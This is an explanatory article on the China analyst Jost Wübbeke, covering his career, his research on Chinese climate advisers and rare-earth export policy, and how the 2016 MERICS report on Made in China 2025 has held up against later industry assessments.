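# Jost Wübbeke: his career and his work on China's resource and industrial policy

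## Who is Jost Wübbeke, and how was he trained?

Jost Wübbeke is a German analyst of China's economy who works mainly on industrial policy, raw materials and supply chains. He is a managing partner of Sinolytics, a consultancy that advises companies and public bodies on China. Before that he co-headed the economy and technology programme at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. His main works are a doctoral thesis on China's rare-earth industry and a 2016 MERICS report on Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's plan to upgrade the country's manufacturing and lead in ten high-tech industries.

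Most public information about Wübbeke's life comes from his employers, who list his posts but seldom date them. Publications and a university record give some exact dates, but the start and end dates of his jobs are known only approximately.

- 2010 (documented): FNI (2010), the Fridtjof Nansen Institute in Norway, published his report on Chinese climate experts.
- 2013 (documented): He published an article on China's rare-earth policy, *Rare earth elements in China* (2013).
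- By April 2016 (approximate start at MERICS): Wübbeke, Meissner and colleagues (2016), in *Made in China 2025*, cite a MERICS paper on car makers that he and Mirjam Meissner published on 19 April 2016. He may have joined well before that.
- 14 November 2016 (documented): The Free University of Berlin accepted his doctoral thesis. The university put it online only in August 2018, hence the later date in Wübbeke (2018).
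- December 2016 (documented): MERICS published the Made in China 2025 report, with Wübbeke as first author.
- After January 2017 (approximate departure from MERICS): ChinaFile (2017), an online magazine, still listed him as head of the programme on 24 January 2017. His old staff page, MERICS's *Jost Wübbeke*, lists him as a former head and gives no date.
- 2018 (approximate start at Sinolytics): Björn Conrad, a co-author of the 2016 report, started the firm that year, according to GPPi's *Björn Conrad*, a profile by the Global Public Policy Institute. Wübbeke's own first day there is undocumented. An undated note in TechNode's *Author Archives* has him as a director, presumably before he became managing partner.
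- July 2026 (documented): Terzer (2026), in *Dr. Jost Wübbeke on semiconductor supply chains and de-risking*, an interview on the firm's own website, introduced him as managing partner and co-founder.

### Studies and research stays

The fullest account of Wübbeke's education is the author note at the end of the 2016 report he wrote with colleagues. According to the note, he studied International Relations and East Asian Studies. During his studies he interned at the German Embassy in Beijing and at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a Berlin research institute that advises the German government and parliament on foreign policy. He was also a visiting researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at the Nansen Institute, which works on environmental questions.

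Sinolytics, his later employer, words the degree differently. Its older biography, *Our Team*, has "International Relations and Economics of East Asia in Berlin and Bochum", and the current one, *Dr. Jost Wübbeke 龙信鑫博士*, has "East Asian Economics". The word order in the older version suggests that he studied politics in Berlin and economics in Bochum, but that is a guess, and none of the biographies gives a year for any of his studies. The difference in wording is small, but it leaves open how much economics he formally studied, since a degree in East Asian Studies can consist largely of language and history. The MERICS note calls him a "visiting researcher" at Tsinghua, while Sinolytics later calls him a "research fellow" there. Sinolytics also describes him as one of the world's leading authorities on China's economy, but he is a partner in the firm and the description is advertising.

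He wrote his doctoral thesis, on a metals industry, at the Free University's Environmental Policy Centre. The choice fits his earlier research on climate policy. When he began studying mining, he was already used to asking how a government makes environmental rules and who gets a say in them.

### The advisers behind China's climate policy

In the late 1980s China's central government saw climate change as a scientific matter with a foreign-policy side, and its policies were limited to research. By 2007 it had made the subject a national priority. *Chinese climate change policy 1988 2013*, a later article listed by the Nansen Institute, traces this shift in detail. The government also set up a National Climate Change Expert Committee early in 2007, according to *Shaping China’s Climate Change Epistemic Community*, a short paper from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. So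 Beijing had plenty of climate advisers by the time Wübbeke took up the subject, and he wanted to know whether they influenced policy.

His answer is a 60-page report, *The Power of Advice. Experts in Chinese Climate Change Politics*. The Nansen Institute's web entry for it names no author, but Kuhn and Zhang (2014) list it under his name in *Survey of Experts on Climate Change Awareness and Public Participation in China*. Wübbeke's main claim, according to the institute's summary, was that experts are important actors in Chinese climate politics and that earlier research on China had underestimated them. Many of the experts' organisations were fairly new, having appeared once the United Nations began negotiating over climate change. They were either universities or "semi-official" institutes, meaning research bodies that were partly inside the state.

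He borrowed his model from regime theory, the branch of international relations that studies how states agree on common rules for a shared problem and keep to them. Scholars in that field often think of science and politics as separate activities, with scientists seeking findings that hold up and politicians seeking decisions they can defend. The science–policy interface is where the scientists' findings reach the politicians. Wübbeke applied this idea, which others had developed for international agreements, within a single country. He examined how much political impact the various research organisations had at each stage of policy-making, then looked for the reasons why some had more than others.

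He considered three such reasons: whether an institute answers to a ministry or another government body, the quality of the knowledge it could offer, and personal ties between researchers and officials. These are easy to confuse in practice, because an institute that belongs to a ministry will tend to have staff who know the ministry's officials, and it may also see data that outsiders do not. Separating them requires cases where one is present without another, such as a university with no ministry above it but a professor whom officials trust.

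Wübbeke found that semi-official institutes in particular, and certain universities, can have a very high impact on political action. Kuhn and Zhang, who read the whole report, add that he counted the experts' relationships with government officials among their most important resources. That is plausible in a political system where so much happens in private. But the finding is about what is possible, and this kind of influence is hard to prove from outside. An official who follows a professor's advice may have been persuaded by it, or may have picked a professor who already agreed.

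Wübbeke wrote about the subject again in a twenty-page journal article, "China's Climate Change Expert Community". Other scholars have used both texts, mostly as a starting point.

Kuhn and Zhang pointed out that Wübbeke had covered only experts at Chinese academic institutions, leaving out environmental groups and foreigners working in China. Their own survey of 133 experts included 50 people from Chinese non-governmental organisations and 21 international experts. It doesn't test his finding, though, because they asked what these people thought about public awareness of climate change, not how much they influenced policy. Staff inside government hierarchies were the hardest to get answers from, since they are not supposed to voice opinions without their superiors' consent. Anyone studying the ties between Chinese experts and officials faces the same problem, and has to ask about a more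 sensitive subject.

Chen, then a doctoral student at Leiden University, provided a closer check on Wübbeke's account by studying local experts in Guangdong, the industrial province next to Hong Kong. Chen used interviews and official documents to follow them through three national pilot programmes: one for low-carbon provinces, one for counting emissions and one for trading emission permits. The most prominent experts worked in semi-official institutions or universities, which matched Wübbeke's account of the most influential experts at the national level. China's main planning agency used the same types of organisation to compile guidelines, bringing in the Energy Research Institute, several institutes of the national academies and Tsinghua, the university that had hosted Wübbeke.

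Chen also went further than the earlier literature, which had dealt mainly with how experts help draw up policies. In Guangdong, experts took part in practically every stage, from training officials to carrying out the programmes and evaluating them. Chen put more weight than earlier work did on how the political setting and the wishes of local authorities shape what experts do.

That last point became the main argument of an Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Experts and the science-policy interface in China's climate policy* (2022), which covers four levels of government from international negotiations down to prefectures. At the national level, experts supplied enough scientific advice, but policymakers also weighed political considerations in their decisions. At lower levels, officials took up advice depending on whether the goals looked achievable, whether success would reflect well on them,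 and what competing regions were doing. These findings qualify Wübbeke's 2010 report, whose three causes all concern the adviser's institutional position, knowledge and connections. Because officials have their own interests, a well-connected institute with excellent data may still have no influence if its proposal makes the local leadership look bad.

### Industrial policy and rare earths

By 2010 Wübbeke had also become interested in rare earths, which were in the news that year because China had cut its export quotas. He told Terzer he was fascinated by "how the raw materials economy and political influence connect". Nearly everything he has written since 2010 has dealt with that connection.

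Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries. China's long-standing tax break for software companies is an example, whereas a tax cut for every company would be ordinary economic policy. Governments can also set targets, hand out money or write market rules that favour some firms over others. Made in China 2025 involves all of these. Wübbeke and colleagues describe a national fund of 139 billion yuan (about 19 billion euros) for computer chips, a semi-official goal that 70 per cent of the industrial robots on the Chinese market should be made in China by 2025, and local subsidy schemes that shut out foreign firms. In rare earths, China's tools have included state-directed mergers and, until it lost a case at the World Trade Organization, export quotas, which are yearly limits on how much of a material may leave the country.

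Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* explains that they are not especially scarce, but are called rare because deposits rich enough to be worth mining are uncommon and the metals seldom occur in pure form. They are also chemically similar, which makes them difficult to separate. Their physical and magnetic properties differ, however, so buyers want particular ones and will pay to have them separated.

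Permanent magnets, which keep their magnetism without an electric current, account for around 95 per cent of rare-earth consumption by value. The strongest common type combines iron and boron with neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium and terbium to improve performance. These magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and weapons, and demand for the four rare earths in them has doubled since 2015. The other rare earths are less sought after. Mines also bring up large amounts of cerium and lanthanum, and without enough buyers for those two, producing the rest becomes harder to sustain.

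Magnet production begins at the deposit, where miners dig out the ore or, in some clays, pump chemicals into the ground to dissolve the metals in place. Plants crush and mill any mined ore and concentrate the useful minerals. Separation, the technical core of the process, then turns the mixture into oxides of single elements. Other plants convert the oxides into metal and the metal into alloy powder, which magnet makers use. The early stages are dirty. Many ores contain thorium and uranium, and leaching can leave acidic liquid and radioactive waste that contaminate soil and water if poorly managed.

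China leads at every stage for which the International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a share. The IEA's most complete figures are for 2024. Its *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), published in July, gives a newer figure for refining. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT), cites a newer figure for mining from the same annual outlook.

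| Step | China's share in 2024, from the IEA | Newest share |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 59%, from BOFIT |
| Refining | 91% | 85% in 2025, from the IEA |
| Making permanent magnets | 94% | No newer figure |

The two mining figures may not describe quite the same thing. The 60 per cent refers to the elements that go into magnets, while BOFIT writes of rare-earth mining generally, so the one-point gap is no sign of decline. The fall in refining is real. It came from new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia, and the IEA expects China's share to drop to 70 per cent by 2035 if planned plants open on schedule. (BOFIT puts the current share at 84 per cent, a trivial difference.)

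In 2005, China made only about half of the world's sintered permanent magnets, which are pressed from powder and baked. China now dominates this last stage of the supply chain more than any other, and it is also where the product is worth most and rivals are building the least capacity. Under current plans, refineries outside China could process about two-thirds of the ore mined outside China in 2035, and magnet factories could handle only a third. A country that opens a mine can therefore still depend on China to process the ore or make the magnets. Wübbeke made much the same point to Terzer in 2026, saying that people underestimate the dependence on refined products and intermediate goods because they think of the problem as one of raw materials.

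## What did he find about China's rare-earth policy?

Wübbeke became interested in the subject after China cut its rare-earth export quota in July 2010. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) reports that the commerce ministry lowered the quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent. The quota for 2010 as a whole fell from about 48,000 tonnes to about 30,000. China then produced about 97 per cent of the world's supply, so foreign manufacturers had almost no other suppliers, and prices jumped. Neodymium oxide, which is used in magnets, rose from about $25 a kilogram in early 2010 to $340 in July 2011.

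The United States took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 13 March 2012, and the European Union and Japan brought parallel cases. *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, the US Trade Representative's record of the dispute, gives the dates. A panel found on 26 March 2014 that China's export quotas and export taxes broke trade rules, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ruling on 7 August. China had until 2 May 2015 to comply. It scrapped the quotas at the start of that year and the export taxes the same year.

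By then the restrictions were already failing. High prices had given foreign companies a reason to open mines and to use less of the metals. In a Financial Times column, *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, Beattie (2015) gave the free market as much credit as the trade rules for defeating the policy. Output from mines outside China rose from about 3,400 tonnes in 2010 to about 21,200 in 2016. China had lost a trade case and helped competitors enter the market, which makes it hard to see what the government had wanted from the quotas.

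### Three explanations for the quotas

Many foreign commentators thought the motive for the cut was power. On 7 September 2010, two months after the cut, a Chinese trawler rammed Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Reports soon followed that China had stopped selling rare earths to Japan. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Vekasi quotes, called China's government "dangerously trigger-happy".

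In his 2013 article in *Resources Policy*, Wübbeke argued that China's export quotas could only be understood as part of a wider restructuring of the rare-earth industry. Beijing was also reorganising companies, trying to conserve the deposits and tightening environmental rules. Foreigners noticed the export limits because those were what hurt them.

He then examined three narratives about rare earths that might have shaped the policy. The geopolitical narrative treats natural resources as instruments of power politics. The environmental narrative concerns the depletion of deposits and heavy pollution in mining regions. In the development narrative, China uses its metals to build up its own industries. He found that the geopolitical narrative only partly explained the policy. The main motives were conservation, environmental protection and the wish for competitive downstream industries, which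 buy refined rare earths and make products from them. In a later book chapter, *China's Rare Earth Industry and End-Use*, Wübbeke (2015) counted makers of magnets and phosphors as downstream and put hard drives and wind turbines in a separate group, the end users.

The timing fits his reading. According to a text from the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2011), a German political foundation, Chinese ministries began limiting the production of rare-earth ores in July 2005. Export quotas dated from 1999 and had been shrinking since 2006. The July 2010 cut can't have been a punishment for an arrest that came in September. But this rules out only the crudest version of the geopolitical explanation, since a government can build up leverage long before it has a particular dispute in mind.

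The design of the quotas is better evidence, and it suggests that they were meant to help industry. In 2000 the government reduced the quota for chlorides, a crude product, and raised it for oxides and metals. Magnets had no quota. By 2008 the government also taxed exports of various rare-earth products at 15 to 25 per cent. Together these measures made the metals cheaper inside China than outside, so a manufacturer could save money by buying its magnets from a Chinese supplier or by moving production to China. Vekasi notes that some Japanese companies had begun to move.

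Wübbeke lists conservation and downstream industry together as main motives, but the evidence for conservation looks a good deal weaker. A country that wants to save its deposits should mine less, whoever the buyer is. In *Rare Earth Elements, Asia's Resource Nationalism, and Sino-Japanese Relations*, an interview from the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, two specialists said that China's mining quotas had been rising while its export quotas fell, and that some statistics put production above even the mining quotas. Poor enforcement may explain mining above quota, but not the decision to raise the quotas. The record is muddled, though, because two ministries set separate mining quotas. The land ministry's rose slightly between 2009 and 2011, while the industry ministry cut its own by about a quarter in 2010.

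### What happened to the policy in practice

His doctoral thesis, *Problems, Strategy and Implementation in China's Rare Earth Industry*, covers the whole programme and what became of it. Wübbeke divides the policy process into three elements. "Problematization" is how a government comes to see something as a problem it must solve, and "strategy" is what it decides to do about it. "Translation" is a term from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how many different actors together produce an outcome. It refers to how a policy changes as people carry it out. For example, an order from Beijing to close illegal mines has to go through a county government whose local factories may depend on the ore.

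Wübbeke's earlier climate research examined how people outside the government influence decisions before officials make them. In his rare-earth study, he looked at how such people affect a decision after it is made, and five of the study's thirteen chapters deal with implementation.

The thesis dates the programme to 2005 and says that the central government stepped it up in 2009. Its abstract describes a top-down effort with "forceful centralization" and coercive enforcement, and gives two main reasons for it. The government believed that rare earths would play a key role in high technology and that China could use its abundant deposits to become more competitive. It also worried that the deposits were running out and that mining and processing were doing dramatic damage to the environment. Deposits could be both abundant and running out because they differ a lot within China. Seaman (2019),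 in *Rare Earths and China*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, notes that depletion was especially rapid in the regions that produce heavy rare earths such as dysprosium. Geopolitics, which had explained part of the policy in 2013, is not one of the abstract's two main reasons.

The programme therefore aimed for fewer and larger companies, less extraction, cleaner production and lower exports. According to the abstract, it underperformed in most of these areas and did best at reorganising the industry.

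China's rare-earth industry had been badly scattered, with as many as 170 registered refiners and more than 130 makers of neodymium magnets before 2010, by Seaman's count. The government wanted a few big state-owned champions, and ended up with six groups that by 2017 held nearly all the official quotas for mining and separation. Beijing had called for mergers as early as 2002, but southern provinces were reluctant to hand a key industry to a company based elsewhere. The result looks like a bargain between the central government and the regions, because the central government controls three of the six groups and provincial or city governments are the main shareholders in the others.

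The attempt to reduce extraction went much worse. According to the thesis, many local governments and organised illegal miners undermined large parts of the policy. Local officials had good reason to tolerate illegal mining, because the ore was cheap and supplied nearby legal processing plants, and a growing industry improved their chances of promotion. Some officials took bribes or owned shares in the mines. The ore became legal once a licensed company somewhere along the supply chain bought it.

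Nobody knows how much illegal mining there was. The consultancy Adamas Intelligence put it at about 30 per cent of total production from 2005 to 2012 and below 20 per cent after 2014, which would mean the crackdown eventually worked. The industry analyst Dudley Kingsnorth estimated that it rose from about 23 per cent before 2013 to more than half after 2017. Wübbeke finished his thesis between 2013 and 2017, and his conclusion that the policy was failing fits Kingsnorth's figures much better than Adamas's.

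Environmental protection suffered from the same problem, since illegal miners ignore pollution rules. China had no emission standards specifically for rare-earth producers until 2011. A year later, officials estimated that restoring the land around Ganzhou, a mining city in the south, would cost $5.8 billion. The city's rare-earth industry had made an average profit of about $0.3 billion a year over the previous decade, so the clean-up would have cost about nineteen years of profits.

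The thesis also counts the export restrictions as a failure. Exports fell, but China had to give up the restrictions after losing at the WTO, and smuggling had weakened the quotas well before that. In 2008 China allowed exports of 57,000 tonnes, yet Europe, the United States and Japan recorded imports of about 71,000 tonnes from China. Beattie was amused that Chinese companies were evading their own government's quotas with the tricks they used to get round other countries' trade barriers.

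### The alleged embargo on Japan

The view that China used rare earths as a weapon rests mostly on the weeks after the trawler collision. In October 2010 Japan's economy ministry surveyed 152 companies and received 66 replies. All 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported difficulties. Vekasi reports that 45 per cent had shipments stopped in the customs area and 35 per cent said that customs had denied them export licences. Premier Wen Jiabao denied on 8 October that China was obstructing the trade. The survey is strong evidence that the trade was disrupted, but the companies couldn't know who had given the order.

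Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, checked the embargo story against Japanese customs data. If Beijing had ordered an embargo, imports of every type of rare earth should have dropped at every port. Johnston looked at monthly imports in the six categories that Japanese customs use, at each of the four ports that handle most of the trade, and found little or no relationship between the 24 figures. From August to September, imports rose in 46 per cent of cases. He concluded that if China's leaders did order an embargo, it was "a very ragged one".

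The September figure proves little, as Johnston partly concedes, because the embargo reportedly began on 21 September and the ships needed several days to arrive. October is a fairer test, and imports rose that month in only 17 per cent of cases, or about four of the 24. A partly effective embargo would produce roughly this result, but July's quota cut might have done so without any embargo. The customs data therefore can't establish whether there was one.

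Seaman offers a way to reconcile the survey with Beijing's denials. He argues that military and local officials, along with port workers, held up shipments on their own initiative to punish Japan, and that the central government pressed the ports to resume. Exporters also had a reason to wait, since prices were rising. When the dispute over the islands flared up again in 2012, more seriously than before, rare-earth exports to Japan continued as normal. He admits that Beijing may still have intended the disruption. According to a timeline from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, Chinese customs also suspended shipments to the European Union and the United States for ten days in October 2010. Neither was a party to the dispute, so local anger at Japan or a plan in Beijing to punish it wouldn't explain that suspension.

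Whoever was responsible for the stoppage, it lasted about two months, while the export quotas lasted about fifteen years. Even if Beijing ordered the stoppage for political reasons, it could still have run the quotas mainly to benefit its own industry.

### The dispute over motives

Vekasi disagrees with Wübbeke more directly. She considers much the same three motives and judges the environmental one unlikely, and economic nationalism and geopolitical leverage more plausible. She partly relies on the WTO's rejection of China's environmental defence. But the judges were deciding what the rules allowed, and they held that China could not use an environmental justification for export taxes at all. That ruling doesn't show whether the concern was sincere. The ruling on quotas is more relevant, because China failed to show that they were justified as conservation and, according to InforMEA's *China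 — Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum* (2014), didn't appeal against that overall finding. Even so, a government may really want to save a resource and choose a method that happens to favour its own factories.

Vekasi also built a statistical model to test whether quotas and prices alone could explain Japan's search for other suppliers. They explained only part of it, and she attributes the rest to Chinese coercion. Her index of import diversity runs from 0, for complete dependence on one supplier, to 1. Japan and the United States both scored around 0.2 before 2010. Japan's score then rose to about 0.6, while the United States' rose and fell back to about 0.4. This is good evidence that Japan felt threatened but weaker evidence about China's intentions, since Japan would probably have reacted the same way to a local stoppage it mistook for an order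 from Beijing.

There is much less disagreement about the industrial motive. Vekasi accepts it, and several other studies also look for domestic explanations. *Reregulation of China's rare earth production and export* examines the domestic roots of the controls over three decades. *China's rare earth sector* treats China as a "competition state", one that organises its economy to help its companies compete abroad. *Contrasting perspectives on China's rare earths policies* (2013) compares the government to a responsible corporation that has to balance the interests of its own stakeholders against those of a world that depends on its resources.

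Yang, who teaches in the Japan studies programme at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, accepts that there was a ban and calls it a clear case of economic sanctions. But she places it within a longer history of resource nationalism, in which a state tries to keep more of the benefit from its raw materials at home. In her account, the policy became more thorough after 2010 because China had failed to control prices and Japan was trying to depend on it less. This is compatible with Wübbeke's finding about the origin of the quotas, but it gives foreign policy a larger part in what followed.

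Wübbeke's approach is limited because studying how a government came to see a problem means relying heavily on what officials said and wrote, and they seldom put plans for coercion on paper. They may also write with a foreign audience in mind. China published a white paper on its rare-earth policy in June 2012, three months after the American complaint, when it had good reason to stress conservation. Earlier documents deserve more trust. A 2005 government notice on the mining industry cited waste, environmental damage and illegal mines years before anyone took China to the WTO over rare earths.

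Such documents support his claim that the restructuring had domestic origins. But they can't rule out that some leaders also saw the quotas as a useful threat, and China's export controls since 2023 have made that possibility more important to consider.

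## What did he do at MERICS, and how has its report on Made in China 2025 held up?

Wübbeke was working at MERICS by the start of 2015, nearly two years before the Free University accepted his thesis. In a foreword dated 10 January 2015, the editor of *Chinas Rohstoffhunger* (Sausmikat, Wen and colleagues, 2015), a German booklet on China's demand for raw materials, thanked him for his advice and gave MERICS as his employer. He also contributed a chapter to the booklet on protests against mining in China. His last dated appearance from this period is an online discussion of Chinese innovation that ChinaFile published on 16 February 2017. He therefore seems to have spent at least two years at the institute, but his start and end dates are not known.

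He shared his post with Mirjam Meissner, so Sinolytics accurately calls him "co-head". The December 2016 report gives each of them the title of programme head, and *China’s High-Tech Strategy Raises the Heat on Industrial Countries*, an article they wrote for The Diplomat that month, lists them as the programme's "heads". Their April 2016 paper on car makers looked at how digital technology would change the Chinese market. They later cited it as a source for a rule that every electric car in China must send its position to government agencies every few seconds.

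### The plan and the 2016 report

China's cabinet issued Made in China 2025 on 19 May 2015, aiming to make the country a leading manufacturer by 2025 and a world leader by 2049. The plan's ten industries were information technology, machine tools and robots, aerospace, ships, railways, new energy vehicles, power equipment, farm machinery, new materials, and medicines and medical devices. Many of these already had their own programmes, which the government now tied together and backed with more money.

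Wübbeke wrote the MERICS report with Meissner, Max Zenglein, Jaqueline Ives and Björn Conrad. The chapters do not name individual authors, so it is impossible to tell which findings are his. The team read Chinese policy documents, specialist journals and newspapers, interviewed more than 60 people from companies, associations and politics, and analysed data on patents and subsidies. They concentrated on smart manufacturing, the use of automation and digital technology, such as robots, sensors and industrial software, in production. Their detailed forecasts therefore cover factories and the firms that equip them, with much less on some of the ten industries.

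Their central argument was that the plan aimed at import substitution, the replacement of foreign products with domestic ones. The plan itself contains few market-share targets, though one is that Chinese suppliers should provide 70 per cent of basic components and materials by 2025. A separate roadmap by 48 academics and more than 400 experts was far more specific. Besides the 70 per cent target for industrial robots, it set 2025 targets of 40 per cent of the home market for Chinese mobile phone chips and 80 per cent for Chinese renewable energy equipment. (One of the report's case studies gives 80 per cent for robots, but later assessments use 70.)

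The industry ministry insisted that the roadmap was a scientific document with no bearing on policy. But Vice-Premier Ma Kai had endorsed it, and Wübbeke and colleagues suspected that ministries were using such papers to tell companies their targets without openly breaking WTO rules. The German ambassador had written to the industry minister to ask about targets for electric cars but received no answer.

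The authors also compared a new Chinese manufacturing fund of 20 billion yuan (2.7 billion euros) with the roughly 200 million euros that the German government had provided for research on similar technology. The comparison is a bit unfair because the Chinese fund bought shares in companies, including the car maker BYD, while the German money paid for research. In *Evolving Made in China 2025*, a 2019 follow-up for MERICS, Zenglein and Holzmann warned that local authorities overstate their funds and often spend much less than they pledge. The nearly 40 billion yuan in local robot subsidies that the 2016 report counted were pledges.

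### The forecast

In 2015 China had 19 industrial robots per 10,000 industry employees by MERICS's count, against 301 in Germany. Given this low base, Wübbeke and his colleagues expected Made in China 2025 to produce a small group of strong national champions within a decade, but no broad upgrading of Chinese industry.

They divided manufacturers into three groups. "Frontrunners", such as the appliance maker Haier, were automating because it was profitable and could succeed even without the plan. "Latecomers", by far the largest group, made cheap goods with cheap labour and would hardly change. The "hopefuls" in between, such as the state aircraft maker AVIC, would modernise only if the government pushed them effectively.

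Wübbeke and his co-authors doubted that it would. Officials preferred installing machines, which they could count, to improving management, and money often went to firms with political connections. Wübbeke had found in his thesis that local governments undermined Beijing's rare earth policy, but they were too keen on Made in China 2025. Their combined targets for the robot industry came to 716 billion yuan by 2020, while the industry ministry expected a market of about 130 billion.

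The MERICS report forecast golden years for foreign companies until about 2020, because Chinese factories would need foreign machines. From 2020 to 2025, the government would close the market as Chinese suppliers learned to make the machines. After 2025, China would lower its barriers if the plan had succeeded, since its companies could then compete without help. If the plan had failed, the barriers would stay and foreign firms would keep their technological lead.

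They considered the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Japan and South Korea most exposed. In all six, the industries that China was targeting produced more than 40 per cent of industrial value added. A chart in the report plots high-tech industry's share of manufacturing against manufacturing's share of the whole economy. It shows how much each country had to lose, but not how likely the loss was.

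Wübbeke and his co-authors mainly advised governments on takeovers. They feared a repeat of Magnequench, an American maker of permanent magnets that Chinese state-owned companies bought in the late 1990s. The new owners built a copy of its factory in China and closed the American one. The report recommended that governments make state-backed buyers disclose who was financing them, widen national-security reviews, and use competition law against subsidised bids. It also recommended investigating whether China's market-share targets broke WTO rules and adopting a small European industrial policy for cyber defence. The authors thought most Chinese investment was good for the companies involved, and did not want to stop it in general.

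### The results, industry by industry

Blaugher and Gordon (2025) provide the most detailed assessment in *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance*, a staff report for a commission that advises the US Congress. They concluded that China had broadly met its goals in half of the sectors they examined. The table gives one main target for each of eight industries.

| Industry | Target (for 2025 unless stated) | Result |
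|---|---|---|
| Electric and hybrid cars | 80% of home market | About 91% in 2024 |
| High-tech ships | 50% of world market | 48% of new orders for petroleum gas carriers, 38% for natural gas carriers |
| Industrial robots | 70% of home market | 52% in early to late 2024 |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% of home market | About 33% |
| Chips | 50% of home market by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020, probably 30% by the end of 2025 |
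| Airliners | 10% of home market | 7% |
| Railway equipment | 40% of sales abroad | 16% |
| Farm machinery | 95% of home market | 90% in 2023 |

They also counted power equipment, space, and medicines and medical devices as successes, and found new materials too broad a category to measure. A missed target doesn't count against the MERICS forecast, though, because MERICS expected China to miss some.

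Robots were the report's main case study, and the forecast was good. Wübbeke and colleagues expected Chinese makers to win the cheap and mid-range parts of the market first and to struggle for longer with advanced robots and components. China now makes 80 to 90 per cent of its mid-range robot components but only 30 per cent of components overall. How fast Chinese makers gained market share is less clear because the starting figures differ. The MERICS report put their share of the home market at about 30 per cent in 2015, while Blaugher and Gordon start from 18 per cent. Mischer (2025) gives 48 per cent for 2024 in the MERICS commentary *Made in China 2025 – successful enough to make an industrial-policy sequel credible*. From either starting point, Chinese makers gained a lot but fell well short of 70 per cent.

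The forecast was also right that China would lack a broad base of competitive **machine tool** suppliers. Two Japanese firms and one German firm hold 69 per cent of the Chinese market for computer-controlled machines. The online magazine The Wire China (2025) graded "machine tools and robots" a success in its ten-year assessment, but discussed only robots in that category.

The results in **aircraft** fit the report's doubts about the hopefuls. The report described an AVIC subsidiary whose futuristic factory was too advanced for the rest of its production. China delivered its first narrow-body airliner in 2023, three years behind the target.

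The report did worse on **electric cars**. It described Chinese car production as very backward compared with that of foreign companies, and mentioned BYD only in passing, as a recipient of state money. BYD sold 69,222 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.27 million in 2024. The report named cars and machinery as the largest industries that China's policy would affect, but it did not predict that the threat to foreign carmakers would come from electric cars. China's own planners didn't foresee this either, and set many of their targets for the fuel consumption of conventional engines.

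The target for **phone chips** is hard to check because the later assessments count all chips together. China's share of world production capacity for older types of chip rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023, but the country remains behind in advanced ones. Wübbeke and his co-authors had expected China to close such gaps partly by buying foreign companies. Their scenarios did not include the American export controls on chipmaking equipment that began in October 2022, which Blaugher and Gordon think probably delayed China further.

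In **renewable energy**, Chinese companies hold 80 per cent of the world market for solar panels and 60 per cent for wind turbines, according to Mischer. These figures don't directly measure China's share of its home market, which was the plan's target, but they leave little doubt that the target was met. The plan explains only part of this success, since China was already on its way to dominating power equipment in 2015.

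Two of the scorecards count **medicine** as a success, but Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that China still depended heavily on foreign companies for biomedical drugs. The assessments differ partly because they measure different things. A country can meet its official targets and still import the most advanced products.

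The report's phrase "small group" now looks like an underestimate. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese firms had taken market share from foreign ones in every targeted sector and were competitive worldwide in electric cars, ships, drones, high-speed rail and telecoms equipment. But in most sectors they still trailed foreign companies in global revenue and the most advanced technology.

### Did Chinese industry as a whole improve?

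The forecast that Chinese industry would not upgrade broadly is harder to judge. The European Chamber (2025), which represents European companies in China, credits the country with significant progress in advanced manufacturing. The main evidence, quoted in a University of Jena summary of the Chamber's report, is that China overtook Germany in robots per 10,000 workers in 2024.

MERICS counted migrant workers when it calculated China's robot density as 19, which made the figure lower. The International Federation of Robotics, which publishes the usual statistics, did not count them. The Wire China reports that China's robot density grew by 2,400 per cent between 2015 and 2023, which would turn 19 into 475. It seems to have compared MERICS's figure with a later one that leaves out migrant workers, in which case the real growth was smaller. China's lead over Germany may also depend on leaving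 them out.

The number of robots avoids this problem. China had 1.8 million in its factories in 2023, more than 40 per cent of the world's total. This is a huge change, but even a correct national average can't show whether the latecomers improved, because the robots may be concentrated in car and electronics plants.

However, Boullenois and colleagues found "profound waste" from duplicated local projects, and stagnant growth in total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from its labour and capital combined. These findings support the 2016 report's warnings about local overspending. But productivity figures for the whole economy cover much more than factories, so they are weak evidence about industrial upgrading.

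The MERICS report probably overestimated how much waste would hold China back. According to the report, subsidised companies normally respond to tougher competition by mass-producing low-tech goods. But in electric cars, at least, waste has not prevented innovation. Manufacturers are now in a price war, yet China's share of world patents in the field has risen by more than four percentage points.

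The report's three-phase forecast has partly held up. The market became more restrictive, but the change began earlier than forecast. Companies told Boullenois and colleagues that 2015 was already a turning point in many sectors. In a 2024 survey by the European Chamber, 58 per cent of European firms said they had missed business in China because of market barriers, the highest share since Made in China 2025 began. The closure was uneven, though. China dropped its rule that foreign car makers must have a Chinese partner, and many foreign firms kept their customers by moving production to China.

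The last phase has only just begun, and so far it fits neither scenario well. China has strong companies in several industries, as in the success scenario, but the state has not stepped back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) describes government intervention as broader than ever. In 2016, Wübbeke and his co-authors had assumed that Beijing would protect its companies only until they could compete.

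### Influence and criticism

The clearest evidence of the report's reception is in the same publication, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce names it as one of three early warnings about the plan, calls its chart of exposed countries widely cited, and judges the warnings "not alarmist". The Chamber is not neutral, since it wrote one of the other two warnings and had translated the Chinese roadmap that all three used. It also complains that governments did too little in response.

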